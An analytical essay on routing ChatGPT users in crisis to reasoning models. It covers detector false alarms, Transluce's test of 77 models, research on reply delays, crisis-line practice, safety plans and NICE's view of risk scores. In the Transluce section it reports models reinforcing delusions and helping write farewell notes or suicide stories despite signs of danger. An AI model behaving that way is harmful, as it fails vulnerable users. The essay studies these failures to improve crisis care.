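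The tests don't always predict how a model will do with ordinary users. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance but did better in a trial with live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that trial result. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on delusions, psychosis and mania, yet appeared slightly better in live use.

Live trials have the opposite weakness. They use real conversations, but sensitive ones are so rare that the results are imprecise. Suppose two models each answer 10 million messages, of which 5,000 show signs of suicidal thoughts, and 2% of the replies to those messages are bad. Each model would give about 100 bad replies. Chance would often produce a difference of 20 between them, and the company would need a difference of about 28 or more to be reasonably confident that one model was better. A company could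 get more precise results by randomly assigning only the flagged messages to a fast or a reasoning model for several months. OpenAI's reports don't include such a trial.

### False alarms when the signal is rare

Routing also depends on identifying which messages show distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

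Imagine a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would find 475 of the 500 and miss 25. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 999,500, which is 9,995 false alarms, or about 21 for every true case. The share of flagged messages that really show suicidal thoughts is the detector's precision:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other messages it wrongly flags. With *p* = 0.0005, *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, precision is about 4.5%. Reducing *f* to 0.001 would raise precision to about 32%, which still means roughly two false alarms per true case. The detector's error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

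False alarms also add up for each user. If someone sends 50 harmless messages in a week and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Real errors would instead fall mostly on people who write about grief, loneliness or fiction with dark themes. This could explain why some users found the router intrusive even if it wrongly flagged only a small share of messages.

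Whether 21 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after the flag. If the user gets a better reply at the same speed, a false alarm does little harm. It matters more if they wait longer, lose the tone they prefer or are asked about their safety because of a poem. Some false alarms will also involve people who are distressed but not suicidal, and they might welcome the extra care.

A well-trained default model avoids much of this problem because it needs no detector. It also reaches the 25 people whose messages the detector missed. Let *d* be the share of good replies from the old default model, *m* the share from the reasoning model, and *t* the share from a retrained default model. Retraining produces more good replies than routing when

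*t* > *rm* + (1 − *r*)*d*

Based on OpenAI's November scores, and assuming a detector that catches 95% of cases, routing would produce acceptable replies in about 46% of conversations about delusions, compared with 94% for retraining. For stated intent to self-harm, routing would do better, at about 96% compared with 89%. The tests were deliberately hard, so these figures don't estimate how often users received acceptable replies. They suggest that OpenAI might have done better to use the retrained model for delusions and keep sending messages about self-harm to GPT-5 Thinking, if the gap on self-harm was real and the extra wait did no harm.

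After OpenAI changed the destination, it still routed sensitive conversations from older models to ones it considered safer, so those users still depended on the detector. In November, it said it might add routing to "specific safer models" if live measurements showed a need. By then, it was describing the destination by its safety record and did not require a reasoning model.

### ChatGPT in late 2026

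OpenAI removed the models in the 2025 arrangement (GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o) from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its release notes for October 2026 don't mention routing for distress, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models when a user seems to be in crisis. Retiring GPT-4o removed one reason to switch, since many of the disputed switches had moved users away from that model.

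Fast and reasoning models were already becoming harder to tell apart. GPT-5.1 Instant could switch reasoning on by itself, GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it reasoned, and an automatic mode chose between the two. Willison found this even more confusing than the original GPT-5 router. The overlap also complicates the later comparisons, because a good reply from GPT-5.1 Instant or its successors may have involved some reasoning.

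Since 7 October 2026, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Reasoning levels run from Instant to Extra High. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still reasoning, then add to the reply without another prompt. In a crisis, this could get a kind first sentence to the user quickly, but if later reasoning finds a danger that the opening missed, the user will already have read the opening.

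Changes unrelated to safety can also affect how long a model reasons. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally reduced a third, Extended, and restored it in early February. A company that routes users in crisis to a reasoning model would need to set the reasoning effort for those conversations separately, or a change meant to speed up ordinary replies could shorten deliberation for them too.

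OpenAI's more recent safety tests don't show whether routing helps, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. It did add simulated conversations in which difficult users raise mental health problems, emotional reliance and self-harm over many turns. These are closer to real use than single messages, but they still test only the model. Reviewing the main GPT-5.5 model in *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw no improvement on these subjects and noted that the measures check only for policy violations.

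### Transluce's test of 77 models

The broadest outside evidence on these products is an evaluation that Transluce published on 31 August 2026. Many of its 157 simulated users represented difficult borderline cases. Judge models scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

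Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that training produced its largest gains on delusions. But Transluce could test the older models only through developer interfaces, so the results may not match what people experienced with those models in consumer apps.

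The remaining failures often came from models treating a person's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user's own death, and they occasionally helped write farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that the models are poor at detecting this and that "they'll still help with the task".

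A router would probably miss many of these requests too. Someone who asks for help with a short story may show no acute distress in that message, even if an earlier one mentioned giving away their belongings. A reasoning model can help only if the router sends it the conversation, or if the user was already talking to one. With more reasoning, the model might then connect the request to the earlier message, but it might also write a better story.

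Schwettmann's team found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support, then write the farewell note anyway. This is some progress, because older models were more likely to provide the harmful material without expressing concern. But a test that checks only for a crisis line would pass such a reply, and a user interface that adds the number automatically would also let it through.

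OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their developer interfaces. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces. Cantor and colleagues had found that apps withheld more answers to very-high-risk questions, but they scored single replies for directness, while Transluce scored a range of behaviours over whole conversations. The two results could both be right if the apps' extra safeguards catch explicit questions but do little when a conversation gradually becomes dangerous.

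Safety routing runs in the ChatGPT app, not the developer interface, so if it greatly improved replies, the app should have done better. Apps had no general advantage over developer interfaces, but this is only weak evidence against a large benefit in 2026. The finding covers three companies' products, and ChatGPT's router may not have switched models in those conversations, either because it missed signs of distress or because OpenAI no longer used it that way.

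For its main findings, Transluce compared newer models with older ones, and apps with developer interfaces, but neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. Transluce has released its transcripts, judges' scores and simulated users, and it used the same simulated users across models. If the 77 variants include one model at two reasoning settings, researchers could compare its replies to the same simulated users without running new conversations. The requests for creative writing would be the best place to start, because even the newest models still fail often enough on them for a benefit from reasoning to show.

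## What delay and visible hesitation do to the user

OpenAI began sending distressed users to its fast model partly so that help would reach them sooner. A few extra seconds matter if they change how a person interprets the reply, or if the person leaves before it arrives. Chatbot experiments mostly measure interpretation, while crisis lines record how many people leave.

### The same chatbot at different speeds

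Early research suggested that people like a chatbot better when it doesn't answer instantly. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) tested delays that varied with message complexity. The delays made the chatbot seem more human, gave users a stronger sense of social presence (the feeling of dealing with a person) and left them more satisfied.

Later work complicated the 2018 result. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 people use a chatbot that replied either instantly or after a delay. The delay had opposite effects on people who had used a chatbot before and people who hadn't. Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn argued in *‘Please, Just Make Service Faster’* (2023) that human-like pauses may also put off customers who expect self-service to be quick. Most people who confide in ChatGPT today have probably used a chatbot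 before, so the 2018 result is a weak guide to how they would react.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 US adults to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for GPT-4o to start each reply. The same model wrote all the replies, though they weren't identical, and the text appeared at the same speed once it started. Participants rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). These gains are about a third of a standard deviation. Trust didn't differ significantly, and people sent about as many messages however long they waited.

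About 27% of participants noticed a 2-second delay, 66% noticed a 9-second delay and 82% noticed a 20-second delay. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical fault, and 7% described frustration, anxiety or disruption. One person who waited 20 seconds wondered "if my internet cut off".

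The software had held back text that GPT-4o was already producing, so participants gave credit for deliberation that never took place. Tan and colleagues warn that artificial delays can lead people to overestimate a system's competence. *Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on human-like typing, cites research in which varied response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice. That would help if the advice were to call a crisis line, but varied timing could also make bad advice more persuasive.

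Delay had worse effects in an experiment closer to emotional support. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) had 160 people in Taiwan chat with GPT-3 companions for five days. The companions replied either almost instantly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Among adults aged 18 to 23, delay lowered satisfaction from 4.11 to 3.29 out of 7 and the intention to keep using the chatbot from 4.33 to 3.43.

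Wang and Lo's data barely support their conclusion that older adults preferred the slower replies. Average satisfaction among participants aged 56 to 81 was 4.20 with delay and 3.89 without, a difference of about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The setting was also unusual, because four characters replied to every message, and one of them was designed to be negative.

### Typing indicators and visible thinking

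People prefer a typing indicator to a blank screen, according to the research review in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025). But people under time pressure felt frustrated and rated a slow partner as less involved even when they could see an indicator. Outside observers of support chats were more forgiving of delays. A clinician who scores a finished transcript is also an outside observer, so expert ratings could underestimate how much a wait bothers the user.

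Tsiakas and Schneegass suggest that studies of delay may conflict because users weren't told what a pause meant. Visible "thinking" gives them an explanation. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested visible thinking in *Watching AI Think*. Each of 234 US adults had two conversations with a chatbot, one about a habit they wanted to change and one about a recent situation that had brought up difficult feelings. One group saw only the reply. The other two first saw a panel that stated the chatbot's aims for five seconds, emphasising either emotional support or expertise. The averages below combine both conversations.

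| Average rating | No visible thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Respect (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.51 | 5.49 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Compared with no visible thinking, the emotional statements significantly raised warmth and empathy, and the expertise statements significantly raised understanding and trust. The table's other differences from the no-thinking group, including in the wish to talk again, could be due to chance.

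One prompt generated these statements and a separate prompt, identical for all three groups, generated the reply, so the statements weren't the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues tried GPT-5 but found it too slow for a flowing conversation, even at minimal reasoning effort. They describe no matching five-second pause for the group without visible thinking, so the wait itself may explain part of the effect.

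Some participants saw the display as a sign of care, and one felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Others found it patronising or fake, or were irritated by the wait. Some were disappointed when a short, generic suggestion followed. Cox and colleagues cite work in which Schmidmaier and colleagues replaced a mental health chatbot's typing indicator with brief reflections such as "That makes me sad", and users perceived more empathy.

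Participants described the emotional statements as non-judgemental, but the study didn't measure whether anyone felt watched. A real reasoning summary could be much less tactful. If someone who has just mentioned suicide sees "assessing whether the user is a danger to themselves", they may fear that the chatbot is about to report them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about a fifth of participants had turned to AI because they feared what might follow if they told a professional. Someone living with an abuser may also dislike the display because it puts more text on the screen, where the abuser could see it.

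### People who leave before anyone answers

Crisis services provide the closest measure of the harm a delay may do, although their users are waiting for a person. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that average monthly waits on the 988 Lifeline, the national crisis line, ranged from 31 to 39 seconds between July 2022 and September 2025. Over the same period, the share of calls that counsellors answered rose from about 83% to 90%. The unanswered 10% in September 2025 amounted to roughly 46,000 calls.

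GAO counts a call as abandoned if it disconnects before a counsellor answers, so those callers include people who changed their minds or whose calls dropped, as well as people who lost patience. In Nevada, the share of calls answered within the state ranged from 73% to 89% in 2025, yet *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that monthly abandonment stayed between 10.5% and 12.1%. This suggests that many people hang up for reasons other than a long wait.

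Abandonment rates also depend on which hang-ups are counted. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) reports an abandonment rate of 18% in Georgia, against a state limit of 3%. The state then stopped counting people who hung up within 30 seconds, which lowered the rate. Most chatbot delays would be shorter than that, so a similar rule would leave out users who quit during them.

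People seem to wait longer by text, perhaps because they can put the phone down. The 988 Lifeline's average wait for texts ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, but counsellors answered nearly all texts in its best month. An answer may still come too late. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (Côté and Lane, 2024) found that 25% of 6,152 requests for help led to no intervention. The most common recorded reason was that the user didn't respond when contact began.

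In Hong Kong, Chiang, Law and Yip (2024), in *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, studied a text service for young people. Of 103,585 people who accepted its terms, 42% left before a counsellor took their case. The researchers estimated how long people would wait before giving up, with an average of 3.46 for new users and 5.29 for returning ones. The paper doesn't print the unit, but its model runs in minutes. They assumed an exponential distribution, so the share of people who have left after a wait of *t* is

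share gone = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average patience. For new users, this gives about 1% after 2 seconds, 9% after 20 seconds and 18% after 40 seconds.

These percentages are only a rough illustration for chatbots. The researchers treated anyone served within a minute as having had no wait, so the curve is least reliable at these short delays. Someone in the middle of a conversation may also be more patient than someone in a queue, or less patient if they are used to instant replies.

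Waiting can also change what people disclose. The Hong Kong service once used an automated questionnaire to prioritise urgent cases. It rated 30% of cases as high risk or in crisis, compared with 1% of those that counsellors screened, and spot checks found that some users had exaggerated to jump the queue. A chatbot that slowed down whenever someone mentioned suicide would create the opposite incentive, and users might learn not to mention it.

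*Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* notes that people seeking help choose online chat partly because it is slow and deliberate. This preference isn't a strong argument for delaying a chatbot's replies, because users can take their time even when the chatbot answers quickly.

### Asking a question instead of waiting

A clarifying question also postpones the full answer, but unlike a silent wait, it shows the user that the system has detected something and lets them correct it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the software disabled the send button until the reply was complete, so participants couldn't add to a message or take it back.

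Most first replies in Nepal and colleagues' conversations included a question about safety. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how real people react to that question.

The Quebec service provides some evidence from real users. People answered questions about their age and reason for contact before joining its queue. Those at risk of suicide also had to say whether they planned an attempt within minutes or hours, and anyone who answered "no" or "unsure" received a short questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Of the 6,300 people in the analysis, only 475 (8%) left before the last question, which asked for a first name or alias. More than half of those who saw that question then left. People planning an imminent attempt were no more likely to drop out than others.

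These users were evidently more willing to discuss suicide than to identify themselves, even by an alias. They had chosen a suicide prevention service, though, and probably expected such questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help with a text to their sister may be more surprised by them. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot should ask about danger before asking for anything that could identify the person.

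Even an automatic question can draw out a disclosure. A US crisis text service replies to every first message with a request for more information. In *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service*, nearly half of the young people discussed abuse in their answer. But all 244 conversations in the study led to an official report, so it can't show how many other people stopped replying.

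The wording and number of questions probably matter. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts said they disliked generic, impersonal exchanges, and a stock safety question could easily sound the same way. A 988 official told Good Morning America that adding options to the line's recorded menu delays care and makes callers more likely to hang up. One question that refers to what the person wrote is therefore a safer choice than a series of standard ones.

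### From ordinary tasks to a crisis

No experiment appears to have varied a chatbot's response delay with people in distress. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study wrote slogans and advised imaginary coworkers, with nothing at stake. Participants in Cox and colleagues' study brought real problems, but mostly everyday ones, and received a single reply to each.

These experiments also provide little evidence about abandonment, because the ratings come from people who stayed to the end, usually for payment. Someone who gave up during a 20-second wait would not have rated the reply.

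People in a crisis probably also look for meaning in a pause, but they may find a different one. A person waiting for a slogan can assume that the software is working on it, while a person who has just written that they want to die may take 20 seconds of silence as shock or rejection. The apparent benefit of a 9-second wait is therefore not a reason to add one to replies in a crisis.

Companies could study this without deliberately delaying anyone's reply. Servers sometimes slow down for reasons unrelated to what a user has written, so researchers could take similar disclosures that received fast and slow replies at the same time of day and compare how many users wrote again. They would also need to follow up with some of those who didn't, because a person who stops writing may have given up on getting help or called a friend.

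## What crisis workers and clinicians gain from slowing down

Crisis counsellors try to answer quickly and then take their time in the conversation, where the person in distress does much of the talking. The waits that drive people away from crisis services come before anyone has replied.

### From first message to follow-up

When someone in crisis texts the 988 Lifeline in the United States, waiting a little longer makes sense because it can get them better help. The text goes first to counsellors in the person's state, who know the local clinics and mobile crisis teams. If none of them answers within about five minutes, it goes to a national backup centre. For calls, the limit is two minutes. Officials told GAO that they chose these limits to balance a short wait against the benefits of a local answer.

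The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) forbid centres to manage demand by delaying immediate support or triaging people by risk. Nobody has to give a name, age or any other identifying detail to get help.

The counsellor must connect with the person and quickly find out whether they are in immediate danger. Counsellors must ask everyone, in whatever words they choose, whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a supplementary guide for crisis centres from the 988 Lifeline, recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. This leaves time to build some rapport, but not for a long talk with someone who may already have made an attempt. A chatbot should often ask sooner, because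 a user who has just mentioned suicide has already raised the subject.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts but isn't in immediate danger, the counsellor can slow down. The next step is a safety assessment that covers the person's desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers", the things that help keep them alive.

The short screening version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale uses a few questions to assess suicide risk. The interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or not wake up, and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If they have had such thoughts, the interviewer asks whether they have considered how they might do it, had some intention of acting, or started to work out a plan they intend to carry out. The interviewer asks everyone whether they have ever done or prepared to do anything to end their life and, if so, whether that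 was in the past three months.

The answers also affect how soon someone should see the person. Many British services use the *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* by Sands, Elsom and colleagues (2016), which a clinician applies over the phone. The table gives some of its typical cases.

| What the clinician learns | Response | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide attempt, or possession of a weapon | Emergency services immediately | The clinician keeps the caller on the line |
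| Acute suicidal thoughts with a clear plan or means | Face-to-face within 4 hours | Telephone support, and recruiting other people to help |
| Suicidal thoughts with no plan | Face-to-face within 24 hours | Telephone support and gathering more information |
| Severe mental illness with significant distress, but not suicidal | Face-to-face within 72 hours | Telephone support and advice |
| Stable, with a low risk of harm while waiting | Face-to-face within 4 weeks | Telephone support and advice |

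One answer about a plan can therefore shorten the wait from 24 hours to four. NHS England's *Mental health access and waiting time standards* set the same two limits for urgent community care. Under those standards, a hospital's mental health team should respond to an emergency department within an hour. These times apply to meeting someone in person, after the caller has already spoken to a clinician, so they don't justify slow replies from a chatbot.

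Under the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors first try to get a person in imminent danger to take part in securing their own safety. They call emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't act to stay safe or an attempt is already under way. A supervisor must be available at all hours for advice and ideally approves the decision beforehand. Vibrant Emotional Health (2024), which runs the network, reports that only a small percentage of 988 calls lead to contact with emergency services.

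The rest of the conversation is slow. The counsellor listens to the person's story, asks about missing details and works out a plan with them. Centres must offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first should take place 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, and staff must try at least three times to reach the person.

Officials told GAO that longer text conversations left counsellors less available for new ones and contributed to lower answer rates in the summer of 2025. A chatbot can talk to one person for two hours without making anyone else wait, but ordinary chatbots don't have a counsellor who phones the person two days later.

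### Asking directly

Doctors have often avoided asking about suicide for fear of planting the idea. In a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% said this worry would stop them assessing suicide risk in elderly patients with depression. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites that survey and reviews 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them.

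One of the better-designed studies compared 1,172 high-school students who answered questions about suicide with 1,170 who did not. Two days later, the first group was, if anything, less distressed. Individual responses varied more than the averages show. Another study followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts through 764 assessment sessions. Their suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of the sessions and fell during 17.5%.

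Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for this is weaker, because several of the studies they cite tested telephone counselling or follow-up calls, which involve much more than asking a question.

Later reviews support the finding of no harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had been asked with people who hadn't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more randomised trials with a low risk of bias. A meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues, summarised by The Mental Elf, found small benefits from taking part in suicide research, about twice as large in adolescents as in adults.

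*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter responding to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out harm to a particular participant. That is true, but nobody can rule out harm from not asking about suicide either, since a counsellor who stays silent may never learn that the person has a plan.

These studies used questionnaires and interviews, which are reasonably close to a typed question from a chatbot. They didn't test a question that appears unexpectedly while someone is getting help with a text message.

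The wording of a reply matters more than the pause before it. *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's guidance for mental health practitioners, advises against leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" It also advises against asking "Can you keep yourself safe?", because that puts the responsibility on a person who may not be able to carry it. It recommends letting people describe their suicidal thoughts in their own words. A chatbot still needs to find out whether the user is in immediate danger, but it can ask what is happening now without asking them to guarantee their safety.

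### What a safety plan adds

A safety plan is a short written list that a person can follow when suicidal thoughts return. The version by psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown has six parts: warning signs, ways of coping alone, people and places that provide distraction, people to ask for help, professional support, and ways to make the surroundings safer. The plan is useful because suicide risk can change quickly. According to NHS England, many people who act on a suicidal impulse had no plan or intention to do so minutes earlier.

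Writing a safety plan has to be slow because most of it depends on things only the person knows. A counsellor can suggest "call a friend", but can't know that the obvious friend is asleep by nine or that an argument with a brother is usually the first warning sign. A model could generate six plausible entries in a second, but some might be useless to that person.

The best-known test is *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*, by Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018). Staff at five hospitals for US veterans made a safety plan with suicidal patients and phoned them after they went home, while four other hospitals provided usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the 1,186 patients in the safety-planning group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the 454 in the usual-care group.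 If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented suicidal behaviour in about one of every 44 patients who received it.

The study was not randomised, so the hospitals or their patients may have differed in other ways. It also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls.

A small randomised trial also supports this. Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk in U.S. Army Soldiers*, assigned 97 soldiers either to write a similar crisis plan or to receive usual care, which included promising to stay safe. An estimated 5% of those with a plan attempted suicide within six months, compared with 19% of the others. Only eight soldiers made an attempt, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Because both groups spoke to a clinician, it is more likely that the content of the conversation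 mattered, not just the attention.

Evidence from crisis lines is weaker. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a survey of 437 adults who had used 988. Two thirds had made a plan with a counsellor, and they were more likely than the rest to say that the call had helped and had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plan may have helped, or people who were already calmer may have been more able to finish one. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, counsellors valued the method, but one said that going through all of it was for "an ideal call".

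### Why NICE rejects risk scores

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised in 2022 against using scores, scales or labels such as "low risk" to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. NICE still recommends that clinicians ask about danger. It says mental health professionals should use the answers to write a "risk formulation", an account of what makes the person more or less safe, and offer care based on that person's needs.

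Risk assessment tools predict self-harm and suicide poorly. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* lists cohort studies in which risk scales did not accurately identify who would harm themselves again or die by suicide. According to a letter from NHS England (2023), fewer than 5% of the people these tools flag go on to have the predicted outcome.

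Low scores can be falsely reassuring too. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still be informative despite that figure. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, staff rate 500 as high risk and 9,500 as low. If 0.5% of the high-risk group and 0.1% of the low-risk group die by suicide, we would expect 2.5 deaths in the high-risk group and 9.5 in the low-risk group. The high-risk patients are five times as likely to die by suicide, yet 79% of the expected deaths are in the low-risk group because it is much larger.

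A service that treated only the high-risk group would therefore miss most of the people who die. This is the strongest reason for NICE's advice on treatment, and it applies even when a tool ranks people fairly well. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) also describes the committee's concern that labels lead staff to see risk as fixed, so they may overlook a new danger.

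The review contains very little evidence. NICE looked for studies that compared risk assessment with no assessment, or assessment alone with assessment plus formulation, and found none. It included two British cohort studies as the best available, but these only compared assessments by different kinds of staff after self-harm, and neither reported deaths by suicide. The committee relied mostly on its members' experience. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise NICE for including so little evidence and drawing such definite conclusions from it.

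The criticism is fair, especially when it is aimed at NICE's broad rejection of prediction. The committee noticed the lack of evidence on machine learning but didn't recommend more research, because it thought new findings were unlikely to change practice. A much more accurate tool would be a reason to reconsider, but until there is one, withholding care because of a low score remains hard to defend.

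The UK triage scale also uses phrases such as "high risk of harm", but its categories set how soon someone responds to what is happening now, and the clinician can change the category after the next answer. In practice the two uses of risk labels can blur, because a person in a lower category waits longer. Crisis protocols for chatbots, such as the three-tier one that Goel and colleagues tested, face the same problem. A tier can help a model choose its next reply, but a low tier should never stop it from asking another question.

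### Telling doctors to be quick or careful

Some medical educators have blamed diagnostic errors on fast, intuitive thinking. If they are right, telling doctors to slow down should make them more accurate. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*. Second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. The researchers told 96 of them to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

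The careful group took 89 seconds per case and the quick group took 69. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The groups came from different years and the researchers did not assign people at random, but the result does not support the idea that 20 extra seconds of care prevent errors.

In both groups, residents spent about 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. The extra time didn't necessarily cause the errors, since people slow down when a case confuses them. Similarly, a language model may write a longer trace because it is already having trouble with the problem.

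More specific tasks have done better. In the structured reflection developed by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, a doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses and tests each the same way. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte had 42 residents work through 16 cases, some quickly and some with reflection. Reflection improved accuracy on complex, unusual cases but made no difference on simple ones.

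Reflection may also correct mistakes caused by a case's resemblance to one seen earlier. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues showed 36 residents a set of cases with a diagnosis attached. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the others. Their accuracy on the lookalikes improved when they reviewed them using structured reflection. Because the reflection always came second, some of the gain may have come from seeing the case again.

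Checklists seem to follow the same pattern. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) gave medical students one of two checklists. A list of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptom helped with difficult cases, but general advice on avoiding bias did not.

Across many such studies, the benefit is small. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, a review by Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), covered 29 studies with 2,732 participants, mostly students and residents. The tools improved accuracy by about 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, about 58% of people using a tool would score above the average of those without one, compared with 50% if the tools had no effect. The review found no type of tool that worked clearly better than the others, so the evidence that specific tasks work better comes from individual experiments.

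A general instruction probably does so little because it doesn't specify what a doctor should do with the extra time. Another 20 seconds won't help a doctor who has never heard of the disease or one who recognised it immediately. A reflection task makes the doctor look for evidence against their first answer, which helps only if that answer was wrong and they know enough to find the evidence.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

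The residents working from written cases are a closer match for a deliberating chatbot than the crisis counsellor, whom people who want chatbots to deliberate may have in mind. Neither group of residents could examine a patient or ask another question. Like a model reasoning in private, they could only reconsider the information they already had.

A little probability shows the limit. Let *u* be the user's real situation, *x* the conversation so far and *r* the model's reasoning trace. The model produces *r* from *x*, without any other access to the user, so

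p(*u* | *x*, *r*) = p(*u* | *x*)

If a tired person and a suicidal person both send the message about skipping a sister's birthday, the model is equally likely to produce any given reasoning trace for each of them. It can't tell them apart by reasoning longer, even for ten thousand tokens, but it can by asking a question, because the answer depends on the person's actual state, *u*.

Suppose that 5% of the people who send that message are suicidal, and that 70% of them say so when asked, while 2% of the others also say yes. After a "yes", the chance that the user is suicidal rises from 5% to about 65%. After a "no", it falls to about 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they show how much one answer can change the estimate of risk. A "no" still doesn't rule out that the user is suicidal, since 30% of the suicidal users in this example denied it.

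Even without new facts, reasoning can help a model identify something relevant in the message or choose what to ask. A model with access to search or earlier conversations can also collect new information before it replies, much as a clinician reads a patient's notes, though old records can't show whether the person is safe now.

Models may have one advantage over clinicians here. NHS England warns that working through a checklist in front of someone feels impersonal, though it accepts that private reminders can help the practitioner. A model can go through a checklist in its hidden reasoning and then ask one natural question. Structured reflection is a reasonable template for that reasoning. The model would consider what suggests that the user is in danger, what suggests otherwise, and what is still missing. If something important is missing, the model should ask about it rather than analyze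 further.

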